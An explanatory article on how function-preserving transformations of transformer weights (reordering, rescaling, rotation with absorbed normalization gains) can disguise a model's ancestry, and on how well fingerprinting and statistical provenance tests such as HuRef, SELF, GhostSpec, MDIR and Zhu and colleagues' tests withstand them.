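Reordering leaves every stored weight intact but changes the order in which the computer adds up the results, which can change the total because of rounding. In bfloat16, for example, 256 + 1 rounds to 256, so adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, while adding 1 + 1 first and then 256 gives 258. Chips usually add in a more precise format and round at the end, which makes the differences much smaller.

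Scaling by a power of two is exact, barring extremely large or small values, because it changes only a number's exponent. Scaling by 10 can introduce rounding error. In the example, the output weight 0.3 has no exact bfloat16 form and is stored as 0.30078125, so for x = 1 the network outputs 20 · 0.30078125 ≈ 6.016 instead of 6. A rotation replaces nearly every weight with a sum of many products, and rounding each sum to bfloat16 can change it by up to 0.4%.

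Such errors are negligible in higher precision. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, transformed the attention weights of GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the outputs matched the originals to machine precision, the smallest difference the number format can represent. Kim rescaled the attention weights of several trained models, including a Llama-style model with 1.1 billion parameters, and the predictions stayed the same.

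An inspector is unlikely to learn much about the ancestor from rounding. Reordering adds no rounding error to the file because it only moves the stored numbers. A rotation does add rounding errors to the weights, but they look like random noise, and an inspector who doesn't know the rotation can't separate them from the weights. If the original model is available, the inspector could run both and find tiny differences in the outputs where an exact copy would show none, but running one model on two kinds of chip can also produce tiny differences.

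Unusual values are a better clue than rounding errors. Training adjusts each normalization gain separately, so a model whose gains all equal exactly 1 has probably undergone some processing. Extreme scaling might also stand out. In eight public models, Kim found that scale factors between 0.837 and 1.077 were enough to balance the norms of paired attention matrices, so a pair that needed a factor of 10 would look odd. A careful developer can avoid both signs by choosing ordinary-looking gains and mild factors.

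Kim points out that compression software routinely rescales or rotates weights before it rounds or removes some of them, so even a clear sign of rewriting is not evidence of concealment. An inspector who finds such a change learns that somebody processed the file after training, but not why, or which model it came from.

The rewritten model may also respond differently to further training. In the two-unit network at x = 1, the rescaling reduces the gradient (the rate at which the output changes with a weight) for the first unit's input weight from 3 to 0.3 and raises the gradient for its output weight from 2 to 20. Plain gradient descent would therefore move the two versions in different directions, even though they start as the same function.

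Kim compared two versions of ELECTRA, a small language model, trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The two versions made identical predictions. Pruning then removed 22 attention heads from each, chosen by gradient size, and the choices differed in four heads. Afterwards, one version classified 94.84% of reviews correctly and the other 50.92%, about the rate for guessing. This was the largest gap in 14 such comparisons, so it doesn't show how large the gap usually is.

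### Is the catalogue complete?

For some simple networks, mathematicians have proved that the known function-preserving changes to the weights are the only ones. According to the survey by Zhao and colleagues, two tanh networks that compute the same function must, under certain conditions, have the same weights up to reordering and sign flips. In ReLU networks, reordering and rescaling don't account for every such change. A unit that computes ReLU(0 · x + 0) and one that computes ReLU(0 · x − 1) both give zero for every input, yet no reordering or rescaling turns one into the other.

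Tran and colleagues' proof for a single attention layer covers models with and without rotary encoding. It assumes that none of the matrices has redundant dimensions and that no two heads compute the same attention scores. Almost all randomly chosen weights meet these conditions. But a developer who adds an empty head deliberately violates the first condition, so an inspector cannot rely on the proof to rule out changes of size.

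Claims about whole transformers need more caution. Wang and Wang claim a complete description for the attention layers of GPT-2, BERT, Llama and Qwen, again outside special cases, and extend it to entire models. They count more than 1.1 million redundant dimensions in a model with 110 million parameters. This count fits a common design with 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and a head width of 64, since 12 · 12 · 2 · 64² = 1,179,648. But they describe the full model's symmetries as a product of separate groups, one for each layer. Reordering or rotating the residual stream changes all layers together, so such a product cannot include it.

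Nguyen and Montúfar give conditions under which complete descriptions of single layers extend to a network built from them. They apply these results to attention and to simpler networks with polynomial activation functions or none, but not to a full commercial-style language model.

Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, say it is still an open question whether the list of known symmetries is complete. They built an automated search that trains a neural network to propose changes to another network's weights, and they report previously unknown symmetries, with demonstrations in pretrained transformers. An inspector therefore can't assume that a test is safe just because it withstands every known symmetry.

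Some of the symmetries in that paper hold only for a particular set of inputs. One part of the network changes, and another part compensates to keep the outputs for those inputs the same. We can do a simple version of this in the original two-unit network by changing the second unit's input weight from −1 to 1 and the first unit's output weight from 3 to 1. The output for x = 1 is still 1 · 2 + 4 · 1 = 6, but the output for x = −1 is now 0 instead of 4. An inspector who compared the two networks only on positive inputs would wrongly conclude that the transformation preserves the function.

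## Which weight measurements survive those changes, and can the changes be undone?

An inspector who suspects a function-preserving transformation can measure a property that the transformation cannot alter, or try to reverse the change before comparing weights. Both approaches work in a two-unit network and mostly work in a real transformer, but several published methods don't account for the normalization gains.

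### Products of paired weights

In the earlier network f(x) = 3 · ReLU(2x) + 4 · ReLU(−x), multiplying each unit's input weight by its output weight gives 2 · 3 = 6 and −1 · 4 = −4. After the swap and the rescaling, the input weights are −1 and 20 and the output weights are 4 and 0.3, so the products are −4 and 6. The same two products remain because rescaling cancels within each product and swapping changes only their order, even though the cosine similarity between the two lists of weights was −0.08.

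The products don't determine the original weights, since an input weight of 1 and an output weight of 6 would also give 6. In such a tiny network they don't identify ancestry either, because they are the slopes of the function on either side of zero, and every two-unit network of this kind that computes the function has the same products. A quantity like this, called an invariant, helps with lineage only if unrelated models usually differ in it, which researchers have to check on real models.

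In a transformer, the useful products come from paired matrices. For the query and key matrices, Q and K, the product is QᵀK, where ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns. If a developer replaces Q with AQ and makes the compensating change to K, the product stays the same:

(AQ)ᵀ(Aᵀ)⁻¹K = QᵀAᵀ(Aᵀ)⁻¹K = QᵀK

Rotary encoding allows fewer choices of A, but the product survives all of them. The product OV of the output and value matrices survives in the same way. Multiplying the matrices for a whole layer gives a sum over the attention heads, so reordering the heads doesn't change the result. In the feed-forward layers, the product DU of the down and up matrices survives any reordering or rescaling of the hidden units.

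### Rotations cancel, but gains do not

These products still depend on the coordinates of the residual stream, which a developer can rotate. Singular values are the natural remedy because they don't depend on the direction of the axes.

Suppose that all normalization gains equal 1 and that a rotation R turns a layer's input x into Rx. To keep the queries the same, the developer replaces Q with QRᵀ, because RᵀR is the identity matrix. The squared singular values of Q are the eigenvalues of QQᵀ, that is, the factors by which QQᵀ stretches the vectors whose direction it preserves. For the rotated matrix:

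(QRᵀ)(QRᵀ)ᵀ = QRᵀRQᵀ = QQᵀ

The singular values are therefore unchanged. Real gains are uneven, however. If Γ is the matrix with the gains on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the layer multiplies its normalized input by QΓ. The developer has to absorb the gains before rotating, so the new file contains QΓRᵀ and gains of 1. Now:

(QΓRᵀ)(QΓRᵀ)ᵀ = QΓRᵀRΓQᵀ = QΓ²Qᵀ

The rotation cancels again, but the gains remain. For example, the earlier matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) has singular values 3 and 1. If the gains are 0.5 and 2, absorbing them gives rows (1.5, 0) and (0, 2), with singular values 2 and 1.5. An inspector comparing the stored matrices would see different singular values, even though the model's function has not changed.

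The inspector can avoid this by multiplying each matrix by its own file's gains before computing anything. The original then also gives 2 and 1.5. The same step corrects the singular values of QᵀK and OV, and it takes almost no computation. Rotation with absorbed gains can defeat a fingerprint that skips this step, even if the fingerprint survives every other change in the catalogue.

### HuRef's three terms

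HuRef, which Zeng and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses all three products. It gets rid of the coordinates by combining each product with token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens when they enter the residual stream. For tokens *i* and *j* with embeddings *e*ᵢ and *e*ⱼ, the three terms are:

*e*ᵢᵀQᵀK*e*ⱼ,  *e*ᵢᵀOV*e*ⱼ,  *e*ᵢᵀDU*e*ⱼ

The method computes these numbers for many pairs of tokens in selected layers and compares two models by the cosine similarity of their numbers. Reordering the stream changes the embeddings and the matrices together, so the numbers stay the same.

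This no longer holds when the gains are absorbed. After the rotation, the first term becomes *e*ᵢᵀΓQᵀKΓ*e*ⱼ, which differs from the original unless the gains are all 1. If the developer also introduces new, uneven gains, they come between the rotation and its inverse, so the two no longer cancel. Zhu and colleagues report that HuRef's tests fail to detect a dependent model after some output-preserving transformations, but their own test, which first matches up the hidden units, still detects it.

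HuRef's result also depends on the choice of tokens. In *SELF*, Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025) searched for tokens that would make two unrelated models look alike. The similarity HuRef measured between Llama-2-7B and Qwen1.5-7B rose from 28% to 95%, although neither model had changed. Whoever chooses the tokens could therefore fabricate a match, so an accuser shouldn't choose them.

### Two fingerprints based on spectra

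Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Ghost in the Transformer*, do without tokens. Their method, GhostSpec, computes the singular values of QᵀK and OV in every layer. It keeps the largest ones, rescales them to run from 0 to 1, and takes the mean squared difference between the two models:

d = (1/r) · Σ (sₖ − tₖ)²

Here *s*ₖ and *t*ₖ are the two models' rescaled singular values and *r* is the number kept. If the models have different numbers of layers, the method looks for the best match between them, with a penalty for skipped layers. It then converts the average distance along this match into a score:

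score = 1 − 1 / (1 + e^(−1000 · (d − 0.00371)))

An exact copy has *d* = 0 and scores 0.976, the maximum. A score above 0.85 counts as related.

The products are essential. After Wang and colleagues rescaled and permuted the weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat, the version of GhostSpec with products still scored 0.976, while a variant that used the singular values of the four attention matrices separately scored 0.26.

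On 55 pairs of models, GhostSpec reached an F1 score of 0.987. F1 combines the share of reported matches that are real with the share of real matches that the method finds, and 1 is perfect. This score somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because Wang and colleagues chose the threshold that maximized F1 on these same pairs. They then tested the same threshold on 12 new pairs with models of about 3 and 32 billion parameters, and the method classified all of them correctly.

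A second version of GhostSpec compares how the average singular value rises and falls from layer to layer. It also got all 12 right, but one unrelated pair scored 0.6097, just below the threshold of 0.61.

Wang and colleagues report no test of the combination that matters most here, rotating the residual stream and absorbing the gains, and their formulas leave the gains out. Their permutation test shuffled the hidden units of the feed-forward layers, whose matrices GhostSpec doesn't use, so the shuffling could hardly have affected the result. In the attention layers, they rotated and scaled the paired matrices, but these changes cancel by construction when the matrices are multiplied.

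They also tried to change the spectra by fine-tuning, found this difficult without harming the model, and concluded that spectral features are "intrinsically tied to model functionality". But absorbing the gains changes the spectra they compute without changing the model's outputs, so those spectra are less closely tied to functionality than they concluded.

SELF uses only the query and key matrices, from which it computes the singular values of QᵀK and the eigenvalues of QKᵀ. The compensating changes to Q and K turn QKᵀ into AQKᵀA⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues. SELF takes the 256 largest values of each type from each of the first eight layers and scales each list, as a vector, to length 1. It then adds up the absolute differences between the two models' lists and counts a total below 24 as a match.

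In the paper's comparisons, the most distant related model was a heavily pruned Llama model, at a distance of 23.3, and the closest unrelated model was Mistral-7B-v0.3, at 34.5 from Llama-2-7B. Fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B were 0.5 to 12.7 away. On LeaFBench, a benchmark with 65 models from seven families, SELF classified 99.6% of pairs correctly, compared with 98.3% for HuRef. Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold of 24 partly because it gave the highest accuracy on that benchmark, although any value from 22 to 26 kept accuracy above 99%.

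The paper tests disguises on OPT-1.3B, a model without rotary encoding. Reordering the entire residual stream moved the fingerprint by only 0.0049, and rewriting the query and key matrices of the first eight layers moved it by 0.026. Neither test folded the normalization gains into the query and key matrices. The paper's formulas omit these gains, so folding them in would change the eigenvalues the fingerprint needs from those of QKᵀ to those of QΓ²Kᵀ, where Γ is the diagonal matrix of gains.

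One other experiment may come closer. Zhang and colleagues pruned Llama-2-7B with SliceGPT, a compression method that rotates the residual stream before cutting it down. The distance stayed below 24 even when the pruning had ruined the model's predictions. That is mildly encouraging, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the rotation from that of the pruning. It also provides little evidence about what happens when a developer chooses uneven gains.

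### Balancing and sorting

An inspector can convert every model to a canonical form instead of looking for invariants. A canonical form is one agreed version among all those that compute the same function. For the two-unit network, the rule could be to rescale each unit until its input and output weights are equally large, then list the unit whose weights have the larger product first.

| | Input weights | Output weights | Norm |
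|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, −1 | 3, 4 | 5.48 |
| Disguised | −1, 20 | 4, 0.3 | 20.42 |
| Canonical form of both | 2.45, −2 | 2.45, 2 | 4.47 |

Both versions end up with the same four numbers, so an ordinary comparison works again. Unlike a list of products, the canonical form is still a working network, so the inspector can run it or measure its weights in any other way.

Balancing erases the information that was in the original scale. As Das and colleagues explained for a network with two weights, very small training steps preserve the difference between the squares of a unit's input and output weights, so this difference reveals something about the starting weights. In the original network it is 4 − 9 = −5 for one unit and 1 − 16 = −15 for the other. Balancing sets both to zero. An inspector who has only the disguised file loses nothing by balancing it, because the developer's rescaling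 already replaced the −5 with 399.91. But an inspector with an untouched file should measure the raw scale before balancing.

Sorting is also fragile. Suppose two units have products of 6.00 and 5.99, and a little fine-tuning changes the second to 6.01. The units swap places in the sorted list, and a number-by-number comparison pairs each with the wrong partner. A real feed-forward layer has thousands of units, so many will have nearly equal values whichever property the inspector sorts by.

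A rotation of the residual stream requires a different rule. The inspector can find the directions in which the token embeddings vary most and use them as the new axes. These directions rotate with the stream, so the original and the rotated copy look the same in their own axes, except that the sign of each axis may be flipped. Here too, further training can mix axes along which the embeddings vary by nearly the same amount, so canonical forms are most reliable for exact copies.

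### Aligning a suspect with a reference model

An inspector who has a suspected ancestor can match the two models' units directly instead of sorting them. The inspector can compute how similar each unit in one model is to each unit in the other, then solve the assignment problem, which means finding the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity.

In the two-unit network, the input weight 2 has a cosine similarity of 1 with the disguised weight 20 and −1 with the disguised weight −1. For the other original unit, the similarities are reversed. The correct pairing therefore totals 2 and the wrong one totals −2. For larger layers, algorithms can find the best pairing in a number of steps that grows roughly with the cube of the number of units. Small changes from fine-tuning affect this matching much less than they affect sorting, because each unit only has to resemble its own partner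 more than it resembles the others.

Zhang and Goldstein (2026), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, combine this with a fit for rotations. Their method, MDIR, begins with the embeddings of tokens that both models share. It treats them as two clouds of points and finds the rotation (or reflection) that brings each token in one cloud as close as possible to the same token in the other. Next it solves an assignment problem to find the reordering that most resembles this rotation, and measures the resemblance with a number *t*. For an embedding with *n* entries, a perfect match gives *t* = *n*. The method then calculates approximately:

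p ≈ n! · e^(−t²/2)

The exponential term estimates how often a random rotation would resemble one particular reordering this closely. The factor n! corrects for picking the best of n! reorderings. With 896 entries, the formula gives evidence of a relationship only when *t* exceeds about 102.

To test MDIR on a model without its original embeddings, Zhang and Goldstein gave Qwen2.5-0.5B a new tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens), set all its embeddings to zero, and trained it on 12 billion tokens. After 1.6 billion tokens, *t* was 94.5 and the result was not significant. After 3.3 billion, *t* was 179.6 (p ≈ 10⁻⁴⁷⁵⁰), and at the end of training it was 325.9 (p ≈ 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁶). A likely reason *t* rose is that the rest of the network still used the old coordinates, so the new embeddings had to fit them.

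Such p-values depend on the assumption that, for unrelated models, every rotation is equally likely. The paper proves this for random embeddings, but trained embeddings aren't random. Zhang and Goldstein tested the assumption by training four models with 291 million parameters, using two seeds and two datasets. Models with different seeds showed no significant match, even when trained on the same data. This supports the assumption, but four small models can't justify an error rate of 1 in 10²⁰⁸⁰⁶, which is far lower than the risk that somebody examined the wrong file.

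MDIR was also the first method to classify every pair in LeaFBench correctly. But Zhang and Goldstein note that no model in that benchmark has had its attention matrices rewritten in the ways their theory covers. High scores there, including those of HuRef and SELF, are therefore weak evidence that a method works against deliberate disguise.

A general rotation is harder for MDIR than a reordering. The fit recovers the rotation, but a random rotation doesn't resemble any reordering, so the first p-value looks like that of an unrelated model. MDIR then uses the fitted rotation to compare matrices inside the layers, where a match between hidden units might still appear. Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge the problem with the first p-value and warn that some combinations of changes might escape their current method. They tested the method on added noise and the new tokenizer, but report no test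 on a rotated model with absorbed gains.

Algebraically, this approach should work if the inspector accounts for the gains. No gain applies to the embeddings before they enter the stream, so the fit should recover the rotation applied to an exact copy almost perfectly. The inspector could then multiply the gains into the matrices of both models, undo the rotation, and compare the layers. The algebra doesn't establish how well this works after further training.

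Alignment could also help recover watermarks. If a model's owner plants a mark at particular positions in the weights, reordering or rotating those weights makes it unreadable. An owner who kept the marked original can, in principle, align the suspect model with it and look for the mark in its old place. By then the alignment has already shown that the models are related, but if the owner gave every customer a differently marked copy, the mark could also show whose copy leaked.

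### Comparing activations

An inspector can also compare two models' internal activations on the same texts. REEF, a method from 2024, does this with centred kernel alignment (CKA). The inspector runs *m* texts through both models and records the list of activations in a chosen layer for each text. The inspector then subtracts each model's average list from its other lists, and the results form the rows of a table X for one model and Y for the other. Each entry of XXᵀ or YYᵀ measures how similar a model's responses to two texts are. The common linear version of CKA is the cosine similarity between XXᵀ and YYᵀ.

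A rotation of the residual stream turns X into XRᵀ, and XRᵀRXᵀ = XXᵀ, so the CKA score doesn't change. If the inspector records the stream itself, absorbed gains don't affect the score either, because they only alter how later matrices read from the stream. CKA also works for models with different widths, because the two tables it compares always have *m* rows and *m* columns. In tests by Wang and colleagues, REEF gave rescaled and permuted copies of Llama-2-7B a perfect score of 1.

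Unrelated models can also score highly. Wang and colleagues compared Mistral-7B with the unrelated Yi-1.5-6B and got 0.830. A descendant of Mistral-7B, enlarged to 11 billion parameters, scored 0.850, so a threshold could hardly separate the two reliably.

The result also depends heavily on the texts. Zhang and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B with seven unrelated models. The scores were between 0.19 and 0.24 on questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, but between 0.59 and 0.68 on film reviews from the SST2 dataset. Any two competent language models probably respond differently to praise and to criticism, whatever their origin, and CKA counts this shared pattern as similarity. On LeaFBench, REEF classified only about 89% of pairs correctly.

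CKA therefore survives the rotation that defeats HuRef, but a high score is only weak evidence that two models share an origin. An inspector should at least choose the texts in advance and report how unrelated models score on them.

### Measurements of a single model

Invariants and alignments help compare two models. But an inspector who wants to know how long a single model was trained has to rely on properties such as the norm of its weights, the power-law exponent of a matrix's spectrum, or the damage from rounding its weights. All of these can change while the model's behaviour stays the same.

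Rounding shows this most clearly. If we round all the weights of the original two-unit network to whole numbers, f(1) is still 6. In the disguised version, the output weight 0.3 becomes 0 and f(1) drops to 0. In the balanced version, each 2.45 becomes 2 and f(1) is 4. Real software chooses a separate scale for each group of weights, which cancels some rescalings but not all.

Published quantization methods first rotate a model to spread a few very large values over many coordinates, which reduces the damage from rounding. An inspector who applied the law of Ouyang and colleagues to such a model would underestimate how much it had been trained.

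Converting the model to a canonical form makes these measurements repeatable, because every disguised version then gives the same value. But the published relationships between exponents, rounding damage and training come from models in their released form, so an inspector would have to measure those relationships again on canonical versions of models with a known history.

The table shows which measurements stay the same under four kinds of change, assuming exact arithmetic and no further training.

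| Measurement | Hidden units reordered | Hidden units rescaled | Paired attention matrices rewritten | Stream rotated, gains absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number-by-number similarity | No | No | No | No |
| Norm of all weights | Yes | No | Only for rotations | No |
| Singular values or spectral exponent of one matrix | Yes | No | Only for rotations | No |
| Damage from rounding | Mostly | No | No | No |
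| HuRef's three terms | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| GhostSpec and SELF as published | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| GhostSpec and SELF with gains multiplied in first | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MDIR's p-value from the embeddings | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the rotation is a reordering |
| CKA of the residual stream | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

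## Can a test show that two disguised models share an ancestor?

A similarity score is evidence of shared ancestry only if the inspector knows how often unrelated models would score just as high. Most fingerprints rely on a threshold chosen from examples, but Zhu and colleagues built a test whose false-positive rate follows from how training works. They call its setting "constrained" because the test fails once a developer rewrites the weights. For rewritten models, they offer a second test that withstood every disguise they tried but has no proven error rate.

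### What counts as independent

A statistical test is an attempt to rule out a null hypothesis, the assumption that nothing of interest is going on. Here the null hypothesis is that the two models' weights are independent, as they are when each model started from its own random weights. Zhu and colleagues treat everything else about training as fixed, including the data and their order.

Two models trained on the same text from different seeds count as independent, as do a teacher and a student that started from fresh random weights and learned from the teacher's outputs. A parent and its child count as dependent, as do two children of one parent, or a model and another built partly from its layers. A low p-value is evidence that the weights have a common origin, but it doesn't show whether one developer used the other's data or model's outputs.

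### Exchangeable copies

The exact test relies on ordinary training treating all hidden units in a layer alike. Every unit's starting weights come from the same random distribution, so every order of the units is equally likely. Optimizers such as Adam then adjust each unit by the same rule, whatever its position. Shuffling the units before training would therefore produce the same finished model, with its units in the shuffled order.

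Shuffling the units of a finished model therefore produces a model that the same training procedure was just as likely to produce. Statisticians call such copies exchangeable. Making them takes almost no compute, whereas each repeat of the training with a new seed would take as much as the original run.

To test model A against model B, the inspector takes three steps:

1. Measure how similar A is to B, comparing the units in file order.
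2. Make *T* copies of A with randomly shuffled units and measure how similar each copy is to B.
3. Count the copies that are at least as similar to B as A itself is. If there are *k* of them, p = (1 + k) / (1 + T).

If B is independent of A, A's actual order has no special relation to B, so A is equally likely to take any rank among the *T* + 1 versions. With 99 shuffled copies, A comes first by chance once in 100 tests, which gives p = 0.01. If B descends from A, each unit of B still resembles the unit at the same position in A. Shuffling destroys this resemblance, so the unshuffled A comes first.

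The proof requires assumptions only about A's training, so the company that trained A can test a suspect model without trusting anything that model's developer says. The assumptions would fail if, for example, the company had set each unit's learning rate according to its position.

The same reasoning applies to distillation. Shuffling a teacher's hidden units leaves its outputs unchanged, so a student trained from fresh weights on those outputs gets no information about the order of the units. The exact test will therefore not detect a relationship between the student and the teacher, except at its usual false positive rate.

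Making copies one by one limits the test, since a p-value of 10⁻⁸ would take 100 million of them. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by solving the assignment problem that an inspector uses to align two models. They match each unit in A with its most similar counterpart in B, then check whether the matches follow the file order. Spearman's rank correlation measures this:

r = 1 − 6 · Σ dᵢ² / (h · (h² − 1))

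Here *h* is the number of units and *d*ᵢ is the difference between a unit's position in A and its match's position in B. If every unit matches the unit in the same position, *r* is 1. If the models are independent, every matching is equally likely, so one can calculate how often chance would produce a given *r*. Fisher's method, a standard formula, then combines the p-values from all layers into one.

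The test can detect even weak correlations. In a layer with 11,008 units, as in Llama-2-7B, a correlation of 0.1 gives a p-value of roughly 10⁻²⁵.

### One shuffle defeats the exact test

If a developer fine-tunes A and then shuffles its hidden units, the order of the units in the new file no longer corresponds to the order in A's. The matching still pairs the units correctly, but their positions now look random, so the p-value is no lower than for an unrelated model. Zhu and colleagues show this with a disguised copy of Llama-2-7B that gave the same outputs as the original. The exact test gave a p-value of 0.52 in the version that uses weights and 0.32 in the version that uses activations.

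The shuffle can make the test miss a real relative, but it doesn't weaken the guarantee against false accusations. A low p-value is therefore strong evidence of shared ancestry even if the suspect's developer is dishonest, while a high one means little unless the inspector can rule out tampering.

### Matching the units twice

The robust test doesn't depend on the order in which a model's file stores its hidden units. In a Llama-type feed-forward layer, a developer who moves a hidden unit's row in the gate matrix must move its row in the up matrix to the same position, or the layer will multiply the wrong numbers.

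The inspector therefore runs the same texts through both models and matches the units twice, once by their gate activations and once by their up activations. If the models are related, both matchings should recover the same shuffle. The test calculates Spearman's correlation between the two matchings.

Suppose a layer has four units, and the inspector records activations at two positions in a text. The suspect model's developer has shuffled the units, doubled the up-projection rows with a compensating change elsewhere, and fine-tuned the model a little.

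| Position in file | Reference, gate | Reference, up | Suspect, gate | Suspect, up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 0) | (3, 3) | (−5, 1) | (−6, 5) |
| 2 | (0, 5) | (3, −3) | (5, 1) | (6, 7) |
| 3 | (−5, 0) | (−3, 3) | (1, −5) | (−5, −6) |
| 4 | (0, −5) | (−3, −3) | (0, 4) | (7, −6) |

The reference's first unit matches the suspect's second, because their gate activations, (5, 0) and (5, 1), point in almost the same direction. The reference's other three units match the suspect's fourth, first and third, so the full matching is 2, 4, 1, 3. The exact test would compare this with the file order 1, 2, 3, 4. The squared differences add up to 1 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 10, so r = 1 − 60/60 = 0, and the test gives no evidence of a shared ancestor.

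The up activations also give 2, 4, 1, 3. The doubling doesn't change the matching because cosine similarity doesn't depend on a vector's length. The two matchings are identical, so the robust test gives r = 1.

An unrelated model might give 2, 4, 1, 3 by gates and 1, 4, 3, 2 by ups. The squared differences then add up to 6, and *r* is 0.4. Of the 24 possible orderings, 9 give an *r* at least that high. Even complete agreement happens by chance once in 24 times with four units, but with 11,008 units it would happen only about once in 10^39,700 times.

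The test also avoids the problem that normalization gains cause for several spectral fingerprints. Rotating the residual stream and absorbing the gains changes the weight matrices, but the gate and up activations for a given text stay the same, apart from any shuffling or rescaling of the units.

### Results on real models

Zhu and colleagues used 21 public models with the Llama-7B architecture, of which six were separately trained base models and the rest were fine-tuned versions. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were dependent and 141 independent. For every dependent pair, the robust test and both fast versions of the exact test returned values no higher than 2.2×10⁻³⁰⁸, about the smallest number that 64-bit arithmetic represents at full precision.

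These pairs included Llama 2 and Llemma, a mathematics model that had received 750 billion further tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2. Zhang and Goldstein give one reason such a trace can last. A rotation that leaves the outputs unchanged also leaves the training error unchanged, so under plain gradient descent the error does not push the weights in that direction. Further training therefore tends to leave the model's internal coordinates where they were, even as it changes what the model computes.

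Comparing outputs was much less reliable. On a standard measure, CodeLlama's token probabilities differed more from those of its ancestor, Llama 2, than the first Llama's did, even though the first Llama was trained independently of Llama 2.

The disguised models had gone through all six transformations in Zhu and colleagues' list. The robust test still gave values below 2.2×10⁻³⁰⁸ for Llama-2-7B itself and for two disguised fine-tunes, Vicuna and Nous-Hermes. HuRef's scores for the same three models, however, were about as low as its scores for unrelated models.

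In a harsher experiment, they replaced one feed-forward layer of Vicuna with a new, randomly initialized layer twice as wide, and trained it to imitate the old one. They did this separately for each of the 32 layers and compared each new layer with the corresponding one in Llama 2. The value was below 10⁻¹⁷⁰ for every layer except layer 31, where it was about 10⁻²⁶. The new layer 31 had also imitated the old one badly, with an error of 2.3 compared with about 0.01 or less for the others.

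Surprisingly, this works even though the new layers inherited no weights. Two gated layers that compute nearly the same function in the same coordinates apparently end up with many of the same units. This makes the test harder to evade, but it also means that a low value for one layer does not prove that the layer's weights were copied, because close imitation inside an otherwise inherited model can produce the same result.

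The same effect lets the test work on models without gates. For GPT-2, Zhu and colleagues trained a gated stand-in for each model's first feed-forward layer and compared the stand-ins. The p-value was 3×10⁻⁶¹ for GPT-2 and a fine-tuned copy, and 0.36 for GPT-2 and OpenAI's earlier GPT, which were trained independently.

### Tracing single blocks

Meta has said that it made Llama 3.2's 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter models by pruning Llama 3.1-8B. Zhu and colleagues tried to find out which parts it had kept. They ran the robust test on all 896 pairings of the 8B model's 32 blocks (each one attention layer plus one feed-forward layer) with the 3B model's 28, and counted values below 10⁻⁴ as matches. If the values behave like p-values, chance would produce an average of about 0.09 matches in the whole search.

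Each of the 3B model's 28 blocks matched a block of the 8B model, in the original order. Blocks 11, 17, 23 and 29 of the 8B model had no match, so Meta seems to have removed every sixth block starting with the eleventh. Within the first block, the matching also indicated which 8,192 of the 14,336 hidden units Meta had kept, and these were spread across the whole layer.

The test matched 13 of the 1B model's 16 blocks to blocks in the 8B model. The three unmatched blocks lie between those matched to blocks 21 and 31 of the 8B model. Before this gap, the 1B model had kept every third block of the 8B model, so the unmatched three may well come from blocks 24, 27 and 30, but the test did not detect those matches at that threshold.

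An inspector can also compare individual matrices, which can reveal a mixture that a single score for the whole model would hide. StripedHyena-Nous-7B, for example, combines some layers from Mistral-7B with a different architecture. In the first block, the exact test's matching procedure gave a p-value of 6×10⁻¹⁹⁰ for the attention query matrix but 0.52 for the gate matrix.

### How far to trust the robust test

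Zhu and colleagues have not proved that the robust test's output is a p-value, although it looks like one. Independent models may learn similar things. If two models trained on the same text each develop a unit that responds to French words, both matchings may pair those units, and the test will then detect some agreement even though the models share no ancestor. Because the test is so sensitive, even a slight tendency for independent models to agree could produce very low values, and combining 32 layers would magnify the effect.

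To check for this, Zhu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models with the OLMo architecture on the same dataset, with different seeds and data orders. After 100 million, 1 billion, 10 billion and 18 billion tokens, the robust test returned 0.81, 0.44, 0.34 and 0.03. None is close to the values for related models, but they fall at every step, the last is below the usual 0.05 threshold, and commercial models train on hundreds of times more text. Four values from one pair of runs are too few to tell whether the decline is chance or a trend.

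The results on public models are more reassuring because those models were trained for much longer. Across the 141 independent pairs, the robust test's values were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as real p-values would be. But these models come from only six base models, which form just 15 different pairs of origins. That is enough evidence to rule out frequent false alarms, but not to confirm an error rate of one in a million, let alone one in 10³⁰⁸. An inspector should therefore report a tiny value as a very strong match, not as the probability of a mistake.

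The test's robustness depends on the conjecture that anyone who reorders a layer's gate rows must reorder its up rows in the same way to keep the output the same. This seems plausible for a typical trained layer, but Zhu and colleagues do not prove it. The conjecture also covers only reordering, and none of their disguised models had a separate scale factor for each unit.

They offer the retraining experiment as indirect support. They argue that if a layer had a very different set of weights that gave the same output and fooled the test, training from scratch should be as likely to find it as to find something close to the original. This is reasonable evidence about what ordinary training produces, but weaker evidence about an opponent who deliberately searches for an unusual solution. The experiment also changed only one feed-forward layer at a time, so the other 31 still had their inherited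 weights and kept the coordinates of the residual stream in place. It doesn't show what happens when a developer retrains many layers together.

Finally, neither test shows whether one model descends from the other, or which is the parent. Llama 2 and its child get the same verdict as two children of Llama 2, and swapping parent and child doesn't change the result. Zhu and colleagues leave reconstructing a family tree to future work.

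### False positives in other tests

The idea of exchangeable copies also works without the suspect's weights. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the order of the training examples. Language models tend to retain later training text better than earlier text. The first developer measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each training example and correlates these probabilities with the order in which the examples appeared. If that order was random, an independent model can show a correlation only by chance, so the p-value is exact.

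The p-value was around 10⁻⁸ or lower for all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned versions of the open models Pythia and OLMo. The test uses only outputs, so function-preserving transformations cannot affect it. However, the first developer needs a record of the training order, and other people have to believe that nobody adjusted it after seeing the suspect model's answers.

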